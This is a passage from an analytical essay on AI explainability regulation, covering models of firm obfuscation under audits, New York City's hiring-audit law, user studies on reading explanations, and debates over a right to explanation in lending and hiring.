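A larger fine can lead a firm to obfuscate instead of invest. With η′ at 0.3 and a fine of 10, the firm invests a little and ends up at x₀ + 0.05. If the fine doubles to 20, the right-hand side becomes 0.4 − 0.6 and the firm obfuscates, ending up at x₀ − 0.1. This example holds compliance fixed. In the full model, the firm also chooses p, and its condition is Ψₚ = mη(x)F, so a larger fine encourages compliance and makes misconduct rarer. Lambin and Raizonville still find that an overly strict regime can lead to obfuscation.

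Society would choose differently. A better audit costs the firm money but prevents harm, so the last term changes sign, and the harm K replaces the fine:

C′(x) = −Ψₓ + η′(x)(1 − p)mK.

With K at 10, η′ at 0.6 and the other numbers unchanged, society would want x₀ + 0.5, while the firm would choose x₀ − 0.1.

In the extreme case, an auditor can detect nothing in the original technology. The regulator then has no reason to audit, and the firm has no reason to comply or to make its technology more explainable. Lambin and Raizonville suggest a minimum standard of explainability for this case, but acknowledge that someone would first have to define explainability precisely and measure it. Sovrano and colleagues' attempt to score XAI methods against the AI Act shows how much such a measure depends on judgment.

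### Making firms disclose how explainable they are

So far the regulator doesn't know x before it audits. Suppose firms must now disclose it. The regulator can adjust its audits to what it learns, so m becomes a function of x, and the firm's condition becomes

C′(x) = −Ψₓ − (1 − p)F × [η′(x)m + η(x)m′(x)].

The new part, m′(x), is the change in audit frequency when a firm becomes more explainable. The regulator may audit explainable firms less because it expects them to comply, or more because those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call the second case regulatory opportunism.

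This example uses the earlier numbers, with η at 0.5. If explainability doesn't help auditors and m′ is −0.2, the right-hand side rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the firm invests more, at x₀ + 0.3 instead of x₀ + 0.2. If η′ is 0.6 and m′ is +0.2, the right-hand side falls to −0.4, and the firm obfuscates more, at x₀ − 0.2 instead of x₀ − 0.1.

Lambin and Raizonville prove that disclosure always increases explainability when η′ is zero. Disclosure can reduce explainability when the fine is small and explainability helps auditors a lot but saves the firm little on compliance. A regulator could avoid this problem by credibly committing not to single out explainable systems for audits, but it would be odd to stop a regulator from focusing on the systems where it is most likely to find violations.

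In the model, the regulator also bears the burden of proof. Lambin and Raizonville note that firms would have a much stronger incentive to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence. The American lending rule works similarly on a small scale, because a lender that can't explain a refusal has already broken the law.

### When full explanations lower welfare

Mohammadi and colleagues treat explanations as part of what customers pay for. Two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as loans. A customer's benefit from one of them is

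u = V + θq − P − t(1 − ξ)d.

V is the basic value of the product, q is its quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and P is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from a poor explanation. The variable d is the distance between the explanation the customer needs and the one the firm offers, t is how much such a mismatch hurts customers, and ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full. A firm pays βq² to provide quality q.

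The model makes several convenient assumptions:

- explanations cost nothing, because free software can compute them;
- a more explainable model is no less accurate;
- customers don't use explanations to game the system, and competitors don't use them to copy it;
- every customer buys from one of the two firms.

If the firms use different explanation methods, each suits different customers and can charge them more. Better explanations reduce this advantage, because customers get a satisfactory explanation from either firm, and the firms then have to compete on price. With t and β both at 1, solving the model gives a price of 1 − ξ. Each firm sells to half the market and spends 1/144 on quality, so its profit is

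(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/144.

At an explanation level of 0.9 each firm earns about 0.043, but at 0.99 each loses about 0.002. If a regulator requires full explanations, both firms leave the market and welfare falls to zero. If the firms use the same method, they don't necessarily make losses, but the model has no equilibrium (a state in which neither firm wants to change its plans) above an explanation level of 4/(9βt), or 0.44 in this example.

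The paper's title overstates this result, because the harm comes from requiring full explanations, not from mandates in general. A mandate set at the best level never produces less total welfare than a rule that lets each firm decline to explain. It adds nothing when βt is small, because customers then choose mainly on quality and both firms are willing to explain without it. It can help when customers care more about explanations, because at most one firm, the one with the higher quality, would then explain voluntarily, and a mandate gives the other firm's customers explanations too. If the regulator's goal is for both firms to explain equally well, a mandate is the best policy.

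The predicted collapse is also less plausible than the rest of the model, because in a real market one lender would probably stay and raise its prices after the other left.

### What the two models leave out

Lambin and Raizonville assume a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and illustrate it with the kind of chart that Rudin criticises for having no data behind it. Mohammadi and colleagues cite Rudin and assume there is no trade-off. If Rudin is right about tabular data, C(x) may be fairly flat for lenders. That would not necessarily make them more transparent, because a flat curve also lowers the cost of obfuscation. If C(x) were a quarter as large in the earlier example, the firm would move four times as far in either direction, to x₀ + 0.8 or x₀ − 0.4.

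Neither model includes a refused applicant. In the duopoly model everyone gets the product, and in the audit model only the regulator looks for misconduct. Both therefore omit the benefit of using an explanation to correct one's file or uncover discrimination, which is the purpose of many transparency duties. They also omit misleading explanations.

Both models also assume that the firm knows the law applies to it, runs its own algorithm and will keep using it, but none of these assumptions held reliably in New York City.

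### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Employers don't have to give reasons for individual rejections, so the law offers evidence of how companies respond to a disclosure requirement but not of how well they explain decisions.

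The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. They don't conclude that the others broke the law, because an employer might not use such a tool, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

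Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover them. It applies only if they rely solely on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software, but only one may need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it.

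An employer that has an audit may still prefer to hide it. The highest penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city has a 1% chance of noticing that a report is missing, the expected penalty is under $5,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the person suing. Lambin and Raizonville predict obfuscation in a similar case, though in theirs the threat comes from the regulator that demanded the disclosure. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

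The published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 2023 reports were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. The researchers can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 across 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine in 386, because one low ratio is enough to include an entire audit in the 53%.

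Missing data make even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that 40 of 100 women advanced, that the most successful group had a rate of 0.5, and that the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.53 if none of them advanced (a rate of 40/150) and 1.2 if all of them did (90/150). Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They don't expect all the applicants with missing data to come from one group. When they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

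Employers without enough real data may use test data in their audits. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits could reveal almost nothing about the tool. An employer can meet the duty to publish with such an audit even though candidates learn nothing from it about their chances.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, examined the enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the Comptroller's December 2025 report. Three-quarters of the test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's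 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

The department relied mostly on complaints, although few candidates can know that a tool rejected them or that an audit is missing. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of the published audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, which would benefit their employer, DCI, a consultancy that conducts these audits.

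In Lambin and Raizonville's terms, both m and η were close to zero. Their model predicts that firms will do little to comply under those conditions, so the poor record doesn't show that disclosure rules must fail. It does show that an unenforced rule can still have drawbacks, since cautious employers gave up their tools while others could ignore the law at little risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules have similar thresholds, which companies can exploit as New York employers did. The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit has no such threshold, because it applies whether a person or a model made the decision. A refused borrower who receives neither reasons nor an offer of them can therefore tell that something is wrong, while a New York job candidate who receives no notice can't.

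### When another company holds the evidence

Even an employer that wants to comply may lack the necessary information. Most employers lease their hiring tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that a proper audit requires access to the vendor's system and training data, which neither the employer nor its auditor usually has. New York placed the duty on employers because the city has power over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere.

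Vendors partly solve this by pooling data from several customers, which the city's rules allow. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue with what appeared to be the same results. An employer's published audit may therefore contain little or no information about its own candidates, even though each employer can set its own pass mark.

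Explaining a single decision is harder still. Suppose an employer's screening tool rejects a candidate in March and she asks why in September. The tool belongs to a vendor, which sent her CV to a language model run by another company. The evidence might be spread out like this:

| Evidence | Company likely to hold it |
|---|---|
| Her CV and the final result | Employer |
| The pass mark | Employer or vendor |
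| The instructions sent to the model with her CV | Vendor |
| The version of the model that answered in March | Model's developer, if it still exists |

Piernot says in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, settings or later processing that shaped the result. Suppliers also update or replace their models. If the employer ran the candidate's CV again in September, it could get a different answer and not know whether the model, the instructions or the pass mark had changed. An explanation based on the new run might be faithful to the current system but not to the one that rejected her.

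American credit law avoids some of this by requiring the company that calculates a score to supply the main factors behind it, and the SCHUFA ruling likewise put the duty on the credit agency. That works if one company produces the score. If several suppliers contribute, there may be no single company that can give the whole explanation, and the one dealing with the candidate would have to obtain the missing parts by contract.

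An employer could require its vendor to record the version, instructions and settings used for every decision and to keep old versions available for as long as candidates can complain. A large employer might get such terms, but a small one probably has to accept the vendor's standard contract. Readable models also make past decisions easier to reproduce, since a lender can file a copy of its scorecard with each decision and recalculate the score years later without a supplier's help.

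## What people do with the explanations they receive

A company can keep every record and send a faithful explanation, and the recipient may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Transparency duties rest on the assumption that applicants will understand their letters, staff will notice when a system is wrong, and people will use what they learn to challenge decisions. For years researchers did little to test these assumptions on neural networks. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ma (2024) surveyed experiments up to May 2022 and found that most used simple models and few tested how non-experts cope with explanations of complex ones.

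### What applicants read into an explanation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, trained a small neural network on credit data and asked lay people to interpret its scores for applicants who wanted a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. Each interviewee saw three explanations of one applicant's score of 31:

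- a feature attribution calculated with SHAP;
- a counterfactual;
- a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input rose or fell and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the researchers asked which three inputs had mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. None of the three explanations contains the answers to all four questions. The interviewees usually understood the information they were given but rarely noticed when the answer was missing. Four of them assumed that the size and sign of an attribution showed what would happen if the input changed. Seven thought that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine ranked the inputs by the shape or size of their curves.

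The first of these mistakes could mislead the woman refused by the two-input loan network. If the lender uses a baseline of zero income and zero debt, her income has a Shapley value of +1.5. She could easily conclude that her income was high enough, although raising it from €30,000 to €50,000 would have got her the loan.

Giving the interviewees more explanations didn't reliably help. When they saw all three explanations together, one person who had ranked the inputs by their curves took the attribution as confirmation that this method was valid. A chatbot that answered each question with a more suitable explanation also left many misreadings uncorrected, because it never told people what was wrong with their first inference.

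Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the chatbot. The new version first tells people why the explanation they are looking at can't answer their question, then shows them one that can. In an online experiment with 316 participants, some saw attributions and others saw curves. Within each group, some had no chatbot, some had one that only pointed out the limits of the explanation, and some had the full version. All participants studied two sample applicants, then answered ten questions without the chatbot about two new ones. Six questions had no answer in the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

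| Help received | Attributions: correct on answerable questions | Attributions: correct on unanswerable questions | Curves: correct on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a short note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and adds a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants with a chatbot also did better on the questions that had an answer, so their improvement didn't come only from choosing "cannot tell" more often. Some of it may have come from practice. They had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each sample applicant, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for participants without a chatbot.

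The three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. A lender that tests its letters by asking customers whether the letters are clear could therefore miss serious misreadings.

Counterfactuals are probably more useful than attributions to applicants who want to know what to do next. All nine interviewees could tell from the counterfactual what the applicant would have to change, and that the changes had to be made together. But in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a 2025 experiment on loan decisions, counterfactuals generally reduced participants' understanding of the interface. These participants were assessing other people's applications, a task for which advice on what the applicant could change is less useful.

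In most of these experiments, the participants haven't been refused anything themselves. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) comes slightly closer to a real refusal by using written scenarios, such as one about a 67-year-old retiree who can't get a loan to renovate her home, but its participants are still reading about someone else. A person who has really been refused knows her own finances and might spot a wrong debt figure that a stranger reading her profile would have no way to notice. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well people can find errors in their own files. They may also overestimate how carefully people read, because refused applicants, unlike participants, aren't paid to spend a quarter of an hour studying an explanation.

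### Whether explanations help staff catch mistakes

Article 14 of the AI Act will require the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to interpret its output and override it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested how well people do this with a language model's advice. They asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the model's advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

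The explanations increased people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help them reject wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points, which was only just statistically significant.

The gain depends on how often the advice is right. If that share is a, then

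change in accuracy = a × (rise in acceptance of correct advice) − (1 − a) × (fall in rejection of wrong advice).

For the explanations, this gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points.

Some participants also saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. This raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.9 points but lowered rejection of wrong advice by 6.1 points. When 75% of the advice is correct, accuracy rises by about 2.2 points overall, a gain too small to confirm in this experiment. If only half the advice were correct and people reacted in the same way, accuracy would fall by 0.6 points. Such a drop could matter for a bank whose system is accurate overall but much less accurate for one group of customers.

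Mishra and colleagues expected people to become more cautious when they saw that the two assessments disagreed, but seeing the disagreement did not change their decisions. Seeing agreement made them more likely to follow the advice, although the advice was no more accurate in those cases. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites more encouraging evidence from an earlier experiment, in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but they were especially easy to mislead when both explanations were wrong.

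Even the most successful group in the car experiment, which saw both the explanations and the separate assessments, was right only 66.9% of the time. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. Across the experiment, they overrode correct advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. These figures don't justify removing human reviewers from lending, because every mistake counts equally in them and the participants had no professional experience of the task.

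*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that a language model's explanations appeared to make people rely more on its predictions but did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. Fewer participants outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent.

Older research is also discouraging. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with AI assistance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve their performance further. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counteract unjustified doubt without encouraging blind acceptance.

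A loan officer would have more training than the participants in the car experiment, who received a fixed payment however well they did. But the officer would also have a queue of applications and perhaps a manager who asks about every override. These pressures, which laboratory experiments don't capture, could make it harder for the officer to act on an explanation even when it reveals a mistake.

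### What legal experts found missing

Lawyers might get more out of an explanation than lay people. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to imagine advising a bank whose software had refused two customers, correctly classifying one as high-risk but misclassifying the other. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

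The software was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, but the explanation methods also work on neural networks. Every expert saw a global SHAP chart, which showed the inputs that mattered most across all customers, and two of three local explanations.

| Explanation | Main gap or difficulty | Could a customer use it to contest the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | Nothing about the customer's own case | Generally no |
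| Local SHAP | Too little about individual inputs; a confusing chart | Opinions evenly split |
| DiCE (two altered profiles that would have been approved) | How the software had chosen these profiles | Yes, by a small majority |
| LORE (one rule for the refusal and one for approval) | How other changes would affect the result | Half said no and half were undecided |

The experts mostly thought that SHAP and DiCE did not help a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair, and they disagreed about LORE. One could not see how to use the DiCE profiles to assess the risk of discrimination. The experts' answers hardly changed between the correct and the mistaken refusal. They also had trouble understanding the explanations, even though several had worked on the subject before. One still said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

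In the interviews, experts asked for plain text alongside the charts and for both global and local explanations. One suggested layering the information so that customers could start with a simple account and click for more. Two argued strongly for adding a justification of the decision, similar to the one Górski proposes.

This was a small study, and the experts were guessing what an average customer would understand. Providing both global and local explanations, as they requested, may also confuse people. One of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees was confused when the two explanations ranked the inputs differently, and nobody had told them that the rankings measured different things. A layered letter would therefore need to state at each level what the information can and can't show.

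### What happens when people use the right

There don't seem to be reliable figures on how many people request an explanation of an automated decision, so most of the field evidence comes from regulators and courts. European law had restricted automated decisions since 1995, but FPF (2022), a Future of Privacy Forum report on case law, found that authorities and courts rarely enforced the 1995 rule. Cases became more common after the GDPR began to apply in 2018.

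In 2021 a court in Amsterdam ordered the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber to give drivers some of the information they had sought. Ola had to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, apparently the first such order by a European court (EU Law Analysis, 2021). According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, Uber had to disclose the data on alleged fraud that it had used to deactivate drivers' accounts.

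People who simply wrote to a company had less success. For *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) surveyed data protection authorities in 30 European countries between December 2020 and July 2021, and 21 replied. Ten answered the question about whether companies explained how their algorithms work when people asked for their data, and seven of those said companies generally did not. Companies often used trade secrets to block or restrict requests. These are the authorities' impressions, not a count of companies' replies, and they predate the CJEU's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet. A researcher writing for the digital rights group Homo Digitalis also reported compliance problems after asking five online platforms to explain their recommendations and targeted advertisements.

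*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) reviews cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. The parties disputed which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain and how to weigh the right against competing interests. Metikoš and Ausloos expect the same questions to arise under the AI Act. Their review covers only complaints that reached an authority or court, so it can't show how many people give up earlier or accept the first explanation they receive.

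Metikoš (2025) worries in *A Procedural Sedative* that companies will choose explanations that reassure people instead of helping them object. The column cites research showing that people can value a fair procedure even when it has no effect on the outcome. It also argues that the GDPR gives people no right to an accurate explanation. This claim is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's words "actually applied".

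Even detailed information about an algorithm may not be enough to win a case. *Beyond Explanation* examines six cases against online platforms in which the algorithms received full scrutiny. All six failed on points of legal doctrine, so better explanations of the algorithms would probably not have changed the results.

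## Arguments for and against mandatory transparency

People often misread explanations of automated decisions and seldom win disputes by using them. Supporters of mandatory transparency can accept this and still argue that institutions owe people reasons, that disclosure exposes faults, or that companies won't build explainable systems unless they are required to. Critics reply that the rules burden the wrong people, hold machines to a standard that humans never meet, or reveal information that others will misuse.

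### Why institutions might owe people reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools and introduced IMPACT, a complex proprietary model whose ratings of teachers fed into decisions about whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain. The philosopher Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, develops this complaint into an argument for a moral right:

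- People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and challenge mistakes.
- Employers, lenders and welfare offices hold power over people who can't realistically avoid them.
- Nobody can advocate for themselves against such an institution without knowing its rules and the reasons for them.
- Institutions can supply this information at a tolerable cost.
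- Institutions therefore owe people explanations.

The right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms. It doesn't require explanations of individual calculations, which are what most XAI methods produce. Instead, Vredenburgh wants institutions to outline their main rules, give the reasons for them, and provide general facts about what leads to the outcomes they reward, such as what helps borrowers repay.

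Knowing the general rule a system follows can be enough to correct its decisions, as an Australian welfare scheme shows. The government looked for overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the next six appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct their debt notices without an explanation of how the software had handled their own file.

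The premise about cost is the weakest. Accurate explanations may be too complicated for most people, simple ones too inaccurate, and personal ones too expensive. Vredenburgh responds by proposing free expert advisers. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people who received a "failure to cooperate" notice no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many cases could also notice a pattern that no single applicant would. Vredenburgh argues that such advisers are affordable because they mostly need general knowledge of the institution, but gives no estimate of the cost.

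Cordasco and Véliz raise a different objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They argue that an explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is true and others can check it, and that requiring such explanations worsens open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go. A hiring manager who must give checkable reasons might rely on years of experience and pass over a better candidate. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify a duty to explain in particular settings.

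Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that the most popular versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

These objections are more convincing for hiring than for consumer credit, where lenders have already decided what to predict and interpretable models are nearly as accurate as opaque ones. The claim about rarity is also hard to establish, because while the reasons stay hidden, nobody can count the bad decisions that only an explanation would reveal.

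### Faults that outsiders find

Disclosure can also help journalists, academics and campaigners find faults in algorithms that made no decision about them. A company has little reason to look for faults that would embarrass it, and an affected person usually lacks the skill to find them. Journalists, academics and campaigners may have both the skill and the motive, but they need access. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, compare them to fire alarms because they alert parliaments, courts and regulators to problems that officials might otherwise miss.

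Without disclosure, outsiders spend much of their effort finding out which automated tools exist. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* reports that the organisation has identified more than fifty such tools in the British public sector. Most known uses came to light through laborious research, including freedom of information requests. The long dispute over COMPAS's secret formula also wasted effort.

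Busuioc and colleagues think that explanations can make this problem worse. Disclosure lets outsiders see the model, its data or its code, whereas an explanation gives them an account in which the owner decides what to include. A company could then appear open while keeping everything else secret.

Busuioc and colleagues reject trade secrecy as a reason to withhold systems from scrutiny in important public decisions. A public authority has to give reasons and submit to oversight, and it can't do either properly with a system it isn't allowed to inspect. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them, and that a minister asked about their quality would refer to the supplier. Busuioc and colleagues want authorities to buy models outright, develop their own, or make suppliers give up proprietary protection as a condition of sale.

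The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Their argument clearly holds for lay readers, so publishing code is not a good way to inform applicants. But it doesn't rule out giving investigators access to the working model, because they could run thousands of invented applications through it, changing one detail at a time to see how the result changes.

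Access doesn't guarantee that anyone will investigate. Idaho's disclosure law, for example, has barely been used. The argument for transparency is also weaker for private lenders, which don't have a public authority's general duty to give reasons. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets helps only in individual disputes, so journalists and researchers learn nothing from it.

The AI Act has a similar limit. Its market surveillance authorities can obtain a system's source code in some circumstances, but confidentiality rules restrict what they can pass on. Busuioc and colleagues also objected that the 2022 draft gave affected individuals no way to complain to these authorities, but the final Act lets anyone do so.

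### Whether a mandate creates demand for better methods

A transparency mandate gives companies a reason to pay for research on honest refusal letters. Without one, they have little reason to do so, because these letters mainly benefit people they have just turned away.

Busuioc and colleagues apply this argument to public purchasing. If authorities had to tell the people affected how their systems work, they would demand more transparent products, and suppliers would have to improve. A large public buyer could have this influence, but a small town choosing between two vendors probably couldn't.

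But a mandate will create demand for faithful explanations only if someone checks whether they are faithful. Otherwise, companies may just demand the cheapest method that satisfies the regulator. Busuioc and colleagues themselves complained that the draft AI Act required systems to be "sufficiently transparent" and largely left providers to judge what that meant. The law has encouraged some useful research, notably on counterfactual explanations, but also methods for completing compliance paperwork.

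### The burden on the person harmed

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, doubt that individual rights can control algorithms. Rights that work on request help only people who use them, and requests for personal data take so much time and persistence that, in their view, mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. Many faults are also visible only when someone compares large numbers of people.

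Suppose a lender refuses 30% of men and 45% of women with similar finances. Each refused woman receives a letter giving true reasons, such as her debt or short credit history. No letter includes the two refusal rates, so none reveals the disparity.

Hundreds of applicants could combine their letters, but someone would have to organise the effort. Edwards and Veale describe an attempt to track political advertising during a British general election by having volunteers install a tool that recorded the advertisements they saw. The results were partial and unrepresentative. EU law has made collective legal action easier since they wrote, but organisers still have to find the people affected.

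They also warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that people can barely use gives the impression that the law has solved the problem. They compare this to online consent. Few people read privacy policies and nobody can negotiate them, yet clicking "accept" still helps to legitimise what the company does with the data.

A law can remove part of the burden by making explanations automatic. American lenders must either tell every refused applicant the reasons or offer to provide them. Public Law Project recommends that British authorities send an explanation with each decision that involves an automated tool, so that people don't have to ask. Vredenburgh's free experts could then collect cases and look for patterns.

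Even an automatic letter wouldn't contain the refusal rates, so the objection is valid against relying on individual explanations alone. But they can still be useful, because an applicant can't learn from statistics on a million borrowers that the bank has recorded her debt wrongly. Edwards and Veale accept that a right to explanation may be a good place to start, but they want the law to put more weight on earlier safeguards, such as impact assessments and duties to build data protection into a system's design.

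### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding a full account of a neural network's inner workings sets an unrealistically high standard for machines, because people accept ordinary reasons from human decision-makers. A loan officer, for example, can't describe what happened in her brain when she refused an application. On their view, the kind of explanation people give each other should be enough.

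This argument works well against requiring a company to account for individual weights or circuits, but the main transparency duties don't require that. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a model made the decision, and the CJEU said people don't need every step of a complex calculation.

There are also reasons to expect more from a machine than from a person. A faulty model can affect applicants at every branch of a bank, whereas a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applications she handles. A model is also easier to test, because a bank can rerun an application with a different sex or postcode but can't make an officer forget the original and decide again. Vredenburgh argues that because explanations of algorithms are possible and cheap, the requirements should be at least as strict as those for humans. Taylor notes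 in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) that Günther and Kasirzadeh would hold automated systems to a higher standard than people.

### Accuracy where someone can check it

The philosopher Alex John London put the case for opaque but accurate systems in medicine in 2019. As Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, presents it, the argument is:

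- Doctors have a duty to prevent harm to patients.
- A less accurate system leaves more diseases undiagnosed and sends more people for unnecessary tests.
- Medicine often uses treatments without a theoretical understanding of why they work.
- Where the causes are poorly understood, hospitals should therefore put accuracy before explainability.

Durán and Jongsma also think that a reliable process can justify trust in an opaque system, but they judge reliability by expert knowledge as well as test scores. By that standard, a program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would be unreliable however well it scored, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. Krishnan argues that data on outcomes are enough to detect discrimination, so even that doesn't require explanations.

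Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't ensure accurate decisions, because people decide whether to follow it. In one experiment, participants tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the two disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters made less effort and did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate.

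This weakens London's argument, but it supports explanations only if they help people rely on a system appropriately. Most experiments have found little benefit from them. Buijsman acknowledges these results and suggests that current methods explain too little, citing a few studies in which explanations designed for the task made the output easier to check. A hospital or bank could also give AI a smaller role, so that staff can explain the final decision without explaining the system.

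The argument also depends on being able to measure accuracy. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, puts independently verifiable outputs in a separate class. A biopsy can often confirm whether a scan showed cancer, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a lender's system receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and refuses 300. Of the 700 borrowers, 665 repay. If all 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, the system was right 96.5% of the time. If all of them would have repaid, it was right only 66.5% of the time. The lender could narrow this range by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but this would cost it money. London's argument therefore works much better for diagnosis than for lending or hiring, where the people with a grievance are those who were rejected, and nobody observes whether they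 would have repaid the loan or done the job well.

### Gaming, copying and leaked data

An explanation that helps an honest applicant may also help someone cheat the system, copy it or learn about other customers. Researchers have demonstrated versions of all three problems, though mostly under conditions that are easier for the attacker than working from a refusal letter.

The applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €40,000 receives a letter saying that the lender would have approved her with a debt of €20,000. She borrows €20,000 from her brother, pays off part of her bank debt and applies again. The private loan doesn't appear in the lender's data, so the network approves her although she owes as much as before. If she had used savings instead, she would have reduced her risk by following the same letter.

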